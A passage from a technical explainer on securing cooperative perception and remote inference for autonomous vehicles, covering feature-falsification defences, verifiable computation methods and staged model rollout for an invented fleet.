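The same study proposes a defence called PoseGuard. For each object that could affect the car's path, it checks whether the shared result differs from what the car sees alone, then compares the senders' features in the small area around the object. It detected 58–84% of the driving attacks on OPV2V and 49–53% on V2X-Real, again with 5% false alarms, and took less than 5 milliseconds. PoseGuard relies mainly on the attacker exaggerating its features to outweigh those of honest cars. Without that exaggeration, single-frame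 attacks on OPV2V still succeeded in 42–68% of cases and PoseGuard caught only 9–15%, so a patient attacker could probably accept the lower success rate in exchange for being detected less often.

### Agreement among vehicles

Another approach is to check which cars agree with one another. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) describes ROBOSAC, a widely used baseline that picks random subsets of the other cars, fuses their data and compares the result with what the receiver detects alone. ROBOSAC keeps a subset whose result agrees well enough. This works against an attacker who corrupts the whole scene. But if the receiver detects 20 objects and a sender adds a false one, 20 of the 21 objects still match, and the sender passes.

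Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, found the same weakness in systems that build up trust over time. A common way to score trust is

$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta},$$

where $\alpha$ counts reports that the evidence supports and $\beta$ counts reports that it contradicts, each starting at 1. Suppose a car describes 19 objects correctly and invents one, for ten frames in a row. Its overall trust is 191/202, or 95%. If the receiver keeps a separate score for each object, the score for the invented one is 1/12, or 8%.

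The SABER system keeps a separate trust score for each object on which a car persistently disagrees with the others, and the lowest score limits the car's overall trust. It ignores the car's own reports when judging whether the disputed object exists. The table shows how the systems handled a single false vehicle on OPV2V with intermediate fusion, after ten frames of attack. MATE is an earlier system with one pooled score per car.

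| System | Attackers flagged | Honest cars flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| MATE | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| SABER | 87.6% | 1.4% |

SABER needs time to detect an attack, so Liu and colleagues don't promise that it will catch attacks that last only one or two frames, or an attacker who keeps switching to a new object. They also did not test the half-metre shifts, which would probably escape detection because a slightly displaced van still counts as a match and the attack lasts only three frames.

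### When the receiving car may be wrong too

ROBOSAC and SABER both trust the receiver's own sensor data. But an attacker can use a laser to deceive the receiver's lidar, and the receiver would then reject honest cars whose data contradicts its own. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes pseudo-random Bayesian inference (PRBI), which treats the receiver's sensor data as no more trustworthy than any other vehicle's. PRBI still requires the receiver's software to work correctly, because that software runs the check.

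PRBI uses the previous frame as its reference. Traffic changes little in a tenth of a second, and the researchers found that the detected objects in successive frames normally have a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack it rarely exceeded 0.3. In each suspicious frame, PRBI divides the cars into two groups, fuses each group's features separately and compares both results with the last good frame. If $k$ cars are malicious, a random group contains none of them with a probability of about $2^{-k}$. PRBI turns this around to estimate the number of attackers from the share $\eta$ of checks that come out clean:

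$$k \approx \log_2 \frac{1}{\eta}.$$

If a quarter of the checks are clean, there are probably two attackers. They are most likely to be among the cars that have never been in a clean group.

In tests with five cars on V2X-Sim, another simulated dataset, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 extra detection runs per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC. PRBI identified every attacker, usually within two to four frames, but when 40% of the cars were malicious, it also wrongly accused 6% of the honest ones. A car alone scored 56 out of 100 for detection. Sharing among honest cars raised the score to 81, and an attack by two of the five cars lowered it to 17. PRBI brought it back to 69, so sharing was still better than relying on one car.

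PRBI can cope with any number of attackers as long as one car is honest, but it assumes that the first frame is correct, so false data sent from the first contact would become part of the reference. It also slows down in larger groups, taking about 100 frames with 15 cars and up to 500 with 20, which is 50 seconds at ten frames a second. The attacks used to test it spoiled much of the scene. Adding one false vehicle to 20 real ones would leave the similarity at about 0.95, so PRBI would probably miss the targeted attacks that SABER was built for.

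### Classifiers for suspicious features

Checks on lists of objects require extra runs of the decoder. CP-Guard+ avoids these runs by examining the features directly. It subtracts each sender's aligned feature map from the receiver's own and passes the difference to a neural network trained to recognise attacks. To train and test this approach, Hu and colleagues created CP-GuardBench, a set of 42,200 labelled examples from V2X-Sim covering five kinds of attack.

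When attackers changed each feature value by up to 0.25, CP-Guard+ detected 97.4% of malicious maps and flagged 0.09% of honest ones. It processed about 70 frames per second on a server, compared with 57 for MADE, a defence that checks agreement with the receiver, and 21 for ROBOSAC. For weaker attacks, with changes of up to 0.1, detection fell to 82%, and to 56% for random noise. When the researchers left one simple attack out of the training data, CP-Guard+ detected 29% of its weak form. They did not test the most important case, in which attackers know about the classifier and design their features to evade it. The results on robust aggregation of training updates showed that such adaptation can help an attacker considerably.

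The next table compares the checks. The studies counted false alarms in different ways, so the last column gives only a rough idea.

| Check | Who must be honest | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and occupied space (CAD) | One car that sees the disputed place | 92 ms | 2–6%, more for pedestrians and distant objects |
| Agreement with the receiver (ROBOSAC) | The receiver and at least one partner | 7.1 extra detection runs per frame with five cars | 2–4% of honest cars |
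| Trust per object (SABER) | The receiver, and other witnesses of the object | Several frames | 1–6% of honest cars |
| Agreement with the last frame (PRBI) | Any one car, and everyone in the first frame | 2.5 extra runs per frame, and 2–4 frames to name the attackers | 0–6% of honest cars |
| Classifier (CP-Guard+) | The receiver | About 14 ms per frame, including detection | About 0.1% of honest maps |
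| Features of one object (PoseGuard) | The receiver | Under 5 ms | 5%, by choice of threshold |

A car that receives ten maps a second from each of four honest neighbours checks 2,400 maps a minute. Even at the lowest of these rates, 0.09%, it would wrongly flag about two of them. It should therefore discard only the flagged frame, and exclude a sender only after repeated flags.

### Three cars and a truck

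Suppose three cars of the invented fleet meet at a junction where a parked truck blocks part of the view. Car A plans to drive past the truck but can't see beyond it, and neither can Car B, which is behind A. Car C is coming the other way, and its features show a cyclist about to emerge from behind the truck.

None of these checks lets A determine whether the cyclist is real. CAD detects no conflict with C's data because the area is unknown to both A and B. ROBOSAC accepts C because nearly all the objects match, and it would also accept C if the cyclist were fake. SABER has no other vehicle's view of the area to draw on. CP-Guard+ detects a difference between C's features and A's, but an honest car with a better view would also produce one. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) calls this "verification asymmetry",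 meaning that a partner is most useful where the receiver cannot check what it sends.

If A rejects every report that no other vehicle confirms, it loses the main benefit of sharing, because C's view of the open road in front of A adds little. A could accept such reports, but its safety would then depend on a single vehicle's report. A second vehicle with the same view may not resolve the problem. If B could also see behind the truck and reported no cyclist, A would have two conflicting reports, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a conflict can remain unresolved when only one honest car can see the area.

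A can act on a report that it only partly believes. If hitting a real cyclist is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down for an imaginary one, slowing down is worthwhile when the report has more than about a 0.1% chance of being true. A should slow down, then check with its own sensors as soon as it can see past the truck. If there is no cyclist and none could have left in the meantime, A lowers its trust in C.

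If C's features instead show an empty space behind the truck, A should drive as carefully as it would without them. A sensible rule is that unconfirmed data may make a car more cautious but never less. With intermediate fusion, A needs an explicit step to enforce this rule, because C's features could also erase objects that A sees itself. A can run the decoder a second time on its own features alone and keep every object found in that run. This restores some of the protection against removal that late fusion had, but requires one extra decoder run per frame.

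The rule does not prevent one attack, in which a malicious car reports cyclists that don't exist to slow down everyone around it. Hard braking could then cause a rear-end collision. Cars should therefore brake gently when only one car reports a cyclist, and they should share their records of reports that turned out to be false.

### When honest features look abnormal

The meaning of the numbers in a feature map depends on the encoder that produced them. Suppose version 1 of the encoder represents a vehicle as the pair (0.9, 0.1) and version 2 represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Each version works well with its own decoder. But if a version 1 car receives features from a version 2 car, they differ from its own by 0.8 in both numbers wherever there is a vehicle. CP-Guard+ is designed for differences close to zero between honest cars, so it could easily misclassify the version 2 car as an attacker.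 Without such a check, A would fuse the features and get worse results.

Song, Kang and Ahn (2026) showed in *HyDRA* that encoders with the same design and training data can still produce incompatible features. They trained one encoder together with the receiver's network and another separately, then measured how well the receiver's decoder could reproduce each sender's list of objects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the jointly trained encoder scored about 0.5 and the separately trained one nearly zero, as low as encoders of a completely different design. On V2X-Real, fusing the incompatible features gave an average precision of 0.364, compared with 0.413 for exchanging lists of objects. The two encoders also differed in their training method, so the experiment doesn't show how much two ordinary versions from one maker would differ. *HeteroPROMPT* (2026) also warns of sharp losses when a new neighbour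 uses a different sensor, model or training data.

HyDRA tests each new sender in this way for up to ten frames, which takes 9.4 milliseconds per frame. It fuses features from compatible cars and uses only the object lists of the rest, which raised average precision to 0.477. When few objects are in view, it may misjudge a compatible car at first, but that car then only contributes less detail. The test does not detect attackers, because it uses the sender's own object list as the reference, and a car that sends false features with a matching false list passes.

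Other methods translate one encoder's features into another's. According to *Faster-HEAL* (2026), most of them require retraining all or part of a network for each new type of car, and those that train only a separate translator require extra computation while the car is driving.

In the hypothetical fleet, the problem would appear with every update. When half of the cars have version 2, the chance that three random neighbours all have the same version as car A is only one in eight. The fleet's two types of computer add smaller differences, because the older one uses 8-bit arithmetic. Two versions on two types of computer make four kinds of car, so the maker would have to test 16 combinations of sender and receiver. The maker could avoid much of this work by leaving the encoder unchanged in most releases and retraining only the later layers.

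Each message should also carry the hash of the encoder that produced it. A car can then fuse features only from encoders that the maker has tested with that car's network, and use object lists from all other cars. The hash needs attestation, because otherwise an attacker could claim to run a different version, and its strange features would look like the result of an update.

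## Running part of a network on a remote computer

In split inference, a car computes features from its own sensor data and a remote computer runs the rest of the network. The car knows both the input and the function that the remote computer is supposed to apply, so it can check the answer by recomputing it, but it usually needs the answer before the check could finish. A car can't check features it receives from another car this way, because it doesn't have the other car's sensor data.

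### Where errors can enter

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, describe the technique as cutting a trained network in two. If $x$ is the camera image, $h$ the layers on the car and $g$ the layers on the server, the answer is

$$y = g(h(x)).$$

In the invented fleet, a car near the junction applies $h$ to an image and sends the features $h(x)$ to the roadside server. The server applies $g$ and returns $y$, a list of objects. This can go wrong in five ways:

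1. The server runs the wrong $g$, such as version 1's layers on version 2's features, or a smaller network that costs its operator less.
2. Someone alters the features on the way or in the server's memory, so the server applies the right $g$ to the wrong input.
3. The server skips the computation, or changes the result before sending it.
4. The server returns a genuine answer to an earlier image.
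5. The answer is correct but arrives too late.

Execution integrity fails in the first four cases. A signature on the answer shows which server sent it but not how the server obtained it. If each request contains a new random number, an outsider can't replay an old signed answer, but a dishonest server can still attach the new number to an old result.

### What the features reveal

Split inference also puts confidentiality at risk, because the server may be able to reconstruct the image from the features. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, trained a reconstruction model on only 4,096 images and their features, without access to the weights of the network under attack. The image classifier ResNet-50 recognised the right object in 71.3% of the images rebuilt from early ResNet-50 layers and in 36.8% of those rebuilt from deep layers. Splitting the network at a later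 layer therefore reveals less, but requires the car to do more of the computation.

Defences include training $h$ to produce less revealing features and deleting some features before sending the rest. Encryption is stronger but far too slow for driving. In *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration*, Li, Zhang and Au (2026) let servers compute on encrypted features without decrypting them, which took about 17 minutes per small image. They assume that the servers follow the protocol, so the encryption gives no evidence that a server ran the right $g$.

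### Recomputing the answer

The car can check the server most directly by keeping $h(x)$ and $y$, running $g$ itself and comparing its result with $y$. It doesn't have to trust the server, but it needs a copy of $g$ and enough time to run it. A car that could do this for every frame before the deadline wouldn't need the server, so in practice it can only check a sample. If the car takes 0.4 seconds to run $g$ and processes ten frames a second, checking one frame in 100 would occupy its processor for 0.4 seconds out of every ten, or 4% of the time.

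The car's copy of $g$ must use the same numerical precision as the server's, because honest answers would otherwise differ too much to compare.

In replicated execution, the car sends the same features to several servers and compares their answers. It needs at least three servers to reject one false answer by majority vote, because two can only reveal that something is wrong. *TAO* reports that replication takes two to three times the computing of a single run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions a variant in which a referee settles disagreements, so one honest server is enough. The car still has to wait for a second answer, and replication helps little if all the servers belong to one operator or share the same software flaw.

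### CheckNet

*CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) proposes a test for image classifiers that takes much less computation. It combines two checks that rely on secrets the server doesn't know.

HashCheck tests whether an output fits its input. A fixed random function turns each output into a 64-bit code, and the maker trains a small network before deployment to predict that code from the input. The car computes both codes and rejects the output if too many bits differ.

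CrossCheck checks the output for tampering. The maker expands the final layer, for example from 10 outputs to 100, and retrains it so that each of 30 secret groups of ten outputs gives the full classification. If a server raises a few outputs to change "pedestrian" to "bin", many groups will probably still give "pedestrian".

For one network, HashCheck needed about 1% as many multiplications as normal inference and 2.9 kilobytes of extra communication. Comiter and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

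| False answer | AUC on two networks |
|---|---|
| Random output | 0.98–0.99 |
| Output changed to alter the class | 0.95–0.97 |
| Genuine output for a different image | 0.87–0.88 |

Replayed answers are the hardest to detect because all the CrossCheck groups agree, so only HashCheck can catch them. The test used unrelated pictures from CIFAR-10, whereas successive frames from a car look almost the same, so an answer replayed from half a second earlier would probably be even harder to detect. The secrets would also be hard to protect, because every car would need them and an attacker would have to break into only one of the 10,000.

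### Trusted hardware on the server

A TEE can produce evidence quickly enough to accompany the answer. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes the steps for an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor. The user's device and the server first agree on a temporary encryption key. The processor then attests that it is a genuine H100 in its protected mode. The two sides then exchange encrypted and signed messages with one-time numbers. The server decrypts the data only inside the protected area, which also addresses the confidentiality risk.

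The protection added less than 1% to the response time of a large language model with long inputs. A detector that runs for 15 milliseconds may well have a higher relative overhead, because the fixed time needed for encryption and data transfer is a larger share of the total. For the invented fleet, the attestation must also include the hash of $g$, since a genuine processor can run the wrong model.

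Using a trusted execution environment (TEE) requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and the code inside the TEE. Secrets can also leak through side channels, which are physical traces such as timing or power use. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) therefore adds a dispute process and random cryptographic spot checks to the TEE. In simulations, this combination kept 99% of the throughput of an ordinary central service and gave provisional results in less than a second. If a car acts on a provisional result, a later spot check can't undo the action.

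### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the server can show that $y$ is the committed model's answer to a given input without revealing the weights. Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, explain how this works for neural networks:

1. The server publishes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that fixes them without revealing them.
2. Both sides express the network as additions and multiplications of whole numbers, using remainders after division by a large prime. Extra conditions cover functions such as ReLU.
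3. The server runs the network and also commits to the values passing through it.
4. The server answers random challenges about the calculation. A hash function can generate these challenges, so the server can send everything as a single proof.

A method called sumcheck can verify much of the server's computation, because most of a network consists of long sums. For example, let $p(a,b) = 2a + 3b + ab$. Its values when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1 add up to $0 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 11$. Suppose a dishonest server reports 12.

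The server must first send the sum over $b$ as a formula in $a$. The correct formula is $5a + 3$, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. To support its false total, the server sends $6a + 3$, whose values add up to 12. The car then picks a random number, say $a = 4$, where the false formula gives 27 instead of the correct 23. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the two formulas almost certainly give different values at a number chosen randomly from a huge range.

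The server must then show that $p(4,0) + p(4,1)$ equals 27. The sum is really 23, so the server sends another false formula, $11b + 8$. The car picks $b = 5$, for which the formula gives 63. It computes $p(4,5) = 43$ itself and rejects the proof because the two values differ. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms needs about 20 rounds. In a real proof, the server uses its earlier commitments to support the final value.

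Checking a proof is therefore fast, but creating one is slow. Sanjaya and colleagues speed up proof creation by cutting the network into blocks and proving them in parallel, with shared commitments to the values that pass between blocks. They tested three image classifiers on a computer with 192 processor cores. The table also includes the result that the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports for a tool called zkPyTorch. That tool may have run on different hardware, so the times aren't directly comparable.

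| System | Network | Time to create the proof | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkPyTorch | VGG-16 | 2.2 s | 31 m |
| zkComposer | AlexNet | 9.8 s | 137 m |
| zkComposer | VGG-16 | 20.6 s | 286 m |
| zkComposer | AlexNet-Wide | 37.4 s | 520 m |
| zkCNN, an older system on the zkComposer computer | VGG-16 | 67.0 s | 930 m |

The zkComposer and zkCNN proofs took less than 3 milliseconds to check, but the networks they covered are small by driving standards. According to *Toward Web 4.0*, the VGG-16 in the original zkCNN work had 15 million parameters. The standard VGG-16 has about 138 million, which suggests that zkCNN used a version for tiny images. A proof for a road-camera detector would probably take considerably longer.

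Xia and colleagues explain that proving takes so much computation because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, whereas many proofs use numbers of about 256 bits, and because the prover has to account for every intermediate value in the network. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance tools, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs as a product.

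A proof may not save the car any work. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports that proving the computation of one block of a language model took 40.9 seconds and checking the proof took about 0.2 seconds, but recomputing the block took only 0.09 seconds. A car that already has the weights of $g$ would do better to recompute. Proofs make more sense when a supplier wants to keep its weights secret and the car can wait for the answer.

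*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that zkCNN is designed to stop a server from proving an answer that its committed model would not give. zkCNN also includes a proof of a model's accuracy, but without a definition of that proof's security, so its guarantee is less clear. Because these proof systems convert a network to whole-number arithmetic, the carmaker would have to run its release tests on the converted version.

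Weaker cryptographic checks are much faster than zero-knowledge proofs. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all the values inside the network and reveals a small selection for checking. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to create a zero-knowledge proof. Sending the evidence, which is about 3.4 megabytes, would take 0.27 seconds at 100 megabits per second. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this approach can expose a server that substitutes another model, but security against a server that invents the internal values is still an open research problem.

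### How TAO settles disagreements

Checking a result by recomputing it requires a limit on how much two honestly computed results may differ, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round differently. *TAO* sets limits for every operation in the network. For each model, it ran 50 inputs on four types of NVIDIA graphics processor, compared the results for every pair of processors, and multiplied the largest differences by three. It sets these limits at several percentiles, so a server can't change every value by the maximum allowed amount.

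TAO accepts an answer unless someone challenges it within a set period. For the roadside server, the process would look like this:

1. The server commits to the model, the features and its answer, and puts down a deposit.
2. A challenger recomputes the answer. If the difference is outside the agreed range, it opens a dispute.
3. The server divides the network into parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger names the first part whose output is out of range, and they repeat this until only one operation remains.
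4. The challenger compares that operation with a worst-case rounding limit. If the result is within the limit, a committee recomputes the operation and votes, using the tighter measured range. The loser forfeits its deposit.

In normal use, TAO's settings slowed a language model by 0.3%. A dispute took 11 to 13 rounds when each round halved the network, and the challenger did the equivalent of 0.39 to 1.24 full runs of computing. The process works only if someone recomputes answers and most of the committee is honest. The maker also has to measure new ranges when it introduces a new chip or software library, or honest servers could fail the check.

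### Harm within the accepted range

An attacker could try to add errors to many operations at once, each small enough to pass. TAO tested this with an optimisation program that was given all the limits. Under the measured ranges, the program never changed the answer of an image classifier or of two language models, and 1,000 honest runs per model caused no false disputes. The worst-case rounding limits are looser, and even a version that assumes rounding errors partly cancel out let up to 2.4% of attacks on one language model succeed.

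The zero success rate doesn't fully establish that the method is safe for a car. With the threefold margin, failed attacks on the image classifier still narrowed the gap in score between the original class and the attacker's target by 10–12%, or about 0.9 points out of nearly 8. The targets were random classes, which seldom scored close to the original. An attack might have changed the classification of an image whose top two classes were less than a point apart.

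Detectors make many such close decisions. If a car counts an object as a pedestrian when its score is above 0.5, a server could change a score of 0.5001 to 0.4999 and stay within the range. TAO suggests fixing a rule for near-ties in advance, so that honest computers make the same choice. A car should use a cautious rule that treats any score within the tolerance of the threshold as a possible pedestrian. To erase a clearly visible person, an attacker would need larger changes, which should fall outside the range.

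The table compares the six methods. Measured times come from different networks and computers, so they indicate only the scale.

| Method | What the car relies on | Extra work | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local recomputation | Its own computer | One run of $g$ per checked frame | After that run |
| Replication on three servers | An honest majority | 2–3 times the computing | With the second matching answer |
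| CheckNet | Secrets that the server doesn't know | About 1% | With the answer, but it misses some false ones |
| TEE | The chip maker and the protected code | Under 1% for a large language model | With the answer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographic assumptions | Seconds to minutes of computing | About 2–37 seconds later for small classifiers |
| TAO | An active challenger and a mostly honest committee | 0.3%, plus 0.39–1.24 runs per dispute | After the challenge period |

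### Spot checks and late penalties

If each car recomputes a random 1% of frames, a server that falsifies one frame has a 99% chance of going undetected. If it falsifies $n$ frames, that chance is $0.99^n$.

| False frames | Duration at ten frames a second | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 99% |
| 10 | 1 s | 90% |
| 100 | 10 s | 37% |
| 300 | 30 s | 5% |
| 460 | 46 s | 1% |

Spot checks are therefore good at finding an operator who routinely uses a model that needs less computation. If the server sends one false answer to each of 300 cars and the cars report failed checks to the maker, the chance of discovery is still 95%, the same as if one car received all 300. Each car must choose which frames to check after it receives the answers, because an operator who knew the choice in advance could process just those frames correctly.

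A penalty can make cheating unprofitable. Under *TAO*'s formula, the penalty must exceed the saving from cheating divided by the probability of detection, if false alarms are negligible. An operator that saves a tenth of a cent per frame and faces a 1% chance of detection would need to lose more than ten cents each time it was caught. But this assumes the attacker cares about the payment, and someone who wants to cause a crash may be willing to lose the deposit.

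Penalties also come too late to prevent harm. If the server omits a pedestrian from its results during the one second when a car should brake, spot checks have a 90% chance of missing all ten frames. Even if a check covers one of them, the result may arrive after the collision. An 11-round dispute over a link with a 50-millisecond round trip would take 0.55 seconds for communication alone. The car therefore needs to detect pedestrians itself, even though penalties may discourage later attacks.

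### Answers from small devices

A car might also receive an answer from a device far weaker than itself, such as a roadside camera that classifies its own images. The car can't recompute the answer because it never receives the image. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, built a system in which such a device proves that it ran the right model on its own sensor's data:

1. The requester signs a request that contains the next value of a counter, so nobody can reuse an old request.
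2. A protected part of the processor checks the request and blocks all other software from the program and model.
3. It switches off interruptions while the program reads the camera and runs the network.
4. It signs the result together with the program, the model's identifier, the request and the counter. If the run doesn't finish, no proof exists.

In a test on a microcontroller board with a 76-kilobyte image classifier, the protection added 0.83 milliseconds to an inference of 1,161 milliseconds, or 0.07%. Signing the result took another 230 milliseconds, so the complete answer took about 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres. That is too slow for emergency braking, but could be fast enough for a warning about ice further along the road.

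Only 1,523 lines of code need full trust, compared with 34,865 if the whole inference program ran in the protected area. Kiri and colleagues assume that the trusted lines have no flaws, and they exclude physical attacks, side channels and attacks that stop the device from working. A flaw in the inference program could still lead to false results. The device also cannot respond to anything else for more than a second during each run, so the method suits only a dedicated camera. As with the proofs of training, the method would not detect a false scene in front of the camera.

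### Deciding what may depend on a remote answer

The decision to run part of a network remotely should start from what happens if the remote computer's answer is false or missing. If the car could hit something before detecting the problem, the function must work fully on board, and the remote answer, like unconfirmed data from other cars, may only make the car more cautious.

| Function | Role of the remote answer | Suitable check |
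|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking and steering | It may add a possible obstacle but never remove one | TEE, plus spot checks |
| Choosing a speed before a blocked view | It may lower the speed but not raise it | TEE, plus spot checks |
| Choosing a route or a parking space | The car may depend on it, since a bad answer costs time | Spot checks or replication |
| Labelling stored images for training | The maker may depend on it, since it can wait | Full recomputation or a zero-knowledge proof |

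For any function that uses the server while driving, the maker must set a deadline that leaves time for the fallback. Li and colleagues calculate the delay of a split network by adding the times for local computing, encryption, transmission and remote computing. Suppose the invented car must have its object list within 100 milliseconds of each image. Its own layers take 10 milliseconds, sending a 4.2-megabit feature map at 100 megabits per second takes 42, the server takes 15, and the answer takes 3 to return, for a total of 70 milliseconds. If the onboard fallback detector takes 25 milliseconds, the car must start it no later than 75 milliseconds after the image, so an extra radio delay of just over 5 milliseconds would trigger it. Running the fallback on every frame and adding the server's objects when they arrive in time would be simpler and safer.

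Each request should contain a frame number, a new random number and the hashes of $h$, $g$ and the features. The server signs all of these together with its answer. The car discards the answer if any of the signed values doesn't match its request, which prevents accidental mixing of versions 1 and 2. While both versions are on the road, the server has to keep a matching $g$ for each. The signed record doesn't prove that the server used that $g$, but if a later spot check fails, the maker can show which server sent the false answer.

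The onboard fallback model needs the same release tests as any other model on the car, including tests in which engineers cut the connection at the worst moment. Its detection range should also limit the car's speed, even while the connection is working. If the server's model detects pedestrians at 80 metres and the fallback only at 50, the car must drive slowly enough to stop within 50 metres.

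## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing a model across the fleet

After both of version 2's engines pass their tests, the maker has to install them on 10,000 cars without exposing every car at once to a fault that the tests missed. It also has to know which model each car runs and be able to withdraw a faulty model quickly.

### From an approved file to the whole fleet

A release could follow these steps:

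1. The maker records what version 2 depends on, such as the runtime and drivers on each onboard computer, the path planner that uses the detector's output, and the roadside server's copy of the later layers.
2. It approves each executable separately. The release record links the hash of each engine to that engine's own test results and to the people who accepted them.
3. It installs version 2 on 500 cars, chosen at random from each type of computer in proportion, which gives 200 older cars and 300 newer ones.
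4. Staff compare these cars with a similar group that still runs version 1. They look at hard braking, late detections, failed integrity checks and the computer's temperature, since owners reported overheating after Tesla's update for its older hardware.
5. If the results stay within limits that the maker set beforehand, it offers version 2 to a larger group and inspects the results again.
6. It accounts for every car, including those that are offline or failed to install the update.

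The comparison group matters because a week of heavy rain would increase hard braking under either version. Before step 3, some cars could also run version 2 in the background, where it detects objects but doesn't affect the driving, and record when its detections differ from version 1's. This safely finds many of the faults, but it needs spare computing power, which the older computers may not have.

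### How much a clean week is worth

If each of the 500 cars drives 100 miles a day for seven days, they cover 350,000 miles. Suppose no car has an event of the kind that the maker is looking for, such as a missed pedestrian. If such events occur at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

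$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

For the pilot group this gives 3 in 350,000 miles, or 8.6 per million. The whole fleet drives a million miles a day, so even after a week with no events, the maker can't rule out eight events a day once every car has version 2. The next table shows how the bound would tighten if every car installed the update promptly and no event occurred.

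| Stage | Cars with version 2 | Days | Total miles so far | Upper bound per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 7 | 350,000 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 7 | 2.1 million | 1.4 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 30 | 32.1 million | 0.09 |

A staged release is therefore good at catching common faults early, but most of the evidence about rare faults arrives after most cars have the update. Showing that a fault occurs less than once per 100 million miles, which is close to the rate of road deaths in the United States, would take 300 days of driving by the whole fleet without that fault. The bound for a single engine is also weaker. The 200 older cars drove only 140,000 miles, so the bound for their engine is 21 faults per million miles.

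The calculation assumes that later driving resembles the pilot. A pilot run during a dry week in one city provides almost no evidence about how the model will perform in snow. For a fault that appears only in particular scenes, the maker should count encounters with those scenes instead of miles, because miles driven without such an encounter provide no evidence about the fault. If the cars pass 150 closed lanes correctly, for example, the failure rate at closed lanes is probably below 3 in 150, or 2%.

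An attacker can break the assumption on purpose. If version 2 misses stop signs with a yellow square on them, and nobody has put up any yellow squares, the pilot cars will record no such failures, however far they drive. The attacker can wait until all 10,000 cars have the model and then put yellow stickers on signs. The bound is still correct for the pilot week, but it doesn't predict what happens once somebody starts using the trigger. Expanding slowly still helps if the supplier discovers a break-in during the second week, because at most 2,500 cars will have the suspect model.

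### How the fleet comes to run several versions

Some cars will not install version 2 promptly. A month after the maker offered it to everyone, its records might look like this:

| Last known state | Older computer | Newer computer | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed | 3,500 | 5,400 | Version 2 |
| Installation failed and the car restored the old model | 100 | 70 | Version 1 |
| Downloaded, waiting for the owner's consent | 140 | 190 | Version 1 |
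| No contact since the release | 260 | 340 | Probably version 1 |

Of the 9,070 cars that tried to install version 2 and reported the result, 98% succeeded. A team that tracks only this figure could overlook the other 930 cars and miss that only 89% of the fleet has confirmed it runs version 2. A car that has not reported may be in a garage without reception, or an attacker may be blocking its updates, so the maker should record its state as unknown. The failures are also worth investigating because they were about twice as common on the older computer.

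If the maker now tries version 3 on 500 of the cars that have version 2, the fleet runs three versions, each compiled into two engines. Every security notice has to cover six executables, and the roadside server needs matching later layers for all three versions. Cars with different encoders may also be unable to combine their features. A car that reconnects after months offline should go straight to the newest approved version, so the maker has to test the direct update from version 1 to version 3 as well as the updates from each version to the next.

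A car without a connection can't receive a withdrawal order. The maker could program optional functions, such as hands-free motorway driving, to switch off when a car has been out of contact for, say, 30 days. That limits how long a withdrawn model can stay in use, but it also lets anyone who can block a car's connection for that long disable the function. Automatic emergency braking should therefore never depend on such a timer.

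### Blocking old versions while keeping a way back

The release counters that stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version of the model also stop the maker from doing so. If version 2 has a dangerous fault on motorways that version 1 didn't have, the maker can't simply reinstall version 1, even though that seems to be the quickest repair. The maker has three main options, and the times in the table are rough estimates for cars that are online.

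| Response | Time to take effect | What the maker needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign version 1 again under a higher number | Hours to gather the key holders, then up to days for downloads | Offline keys, and proof that version 1 still works with the car's other software | It brings back every flaw that version 2 fixed |
| Disable a function | Minutes to hours | A small signed command, and tests of the car without the function | The function's benefits disappear too |
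| Restrict where cars drive | Minutes to hours | Knowledge of where the fault appears, and accurate maps | It doesn't help with a fault that can appear anywhere |

The maker could speed up the first option by storing version 1 on each car and signing it in advance under a higher number. However, anyone who obtained that signed file and the online keys could use them to roll cars back. It would be safer to leave the file unsigned, practise the signing and keep enough key holders on call.

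Disabling a function is attractive when a driver can take over. It is a poor choice for emergency braking, because a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 is still far better than none. Driverless taxis can't operate without their detectors, so disabling the detector means suspending the service.

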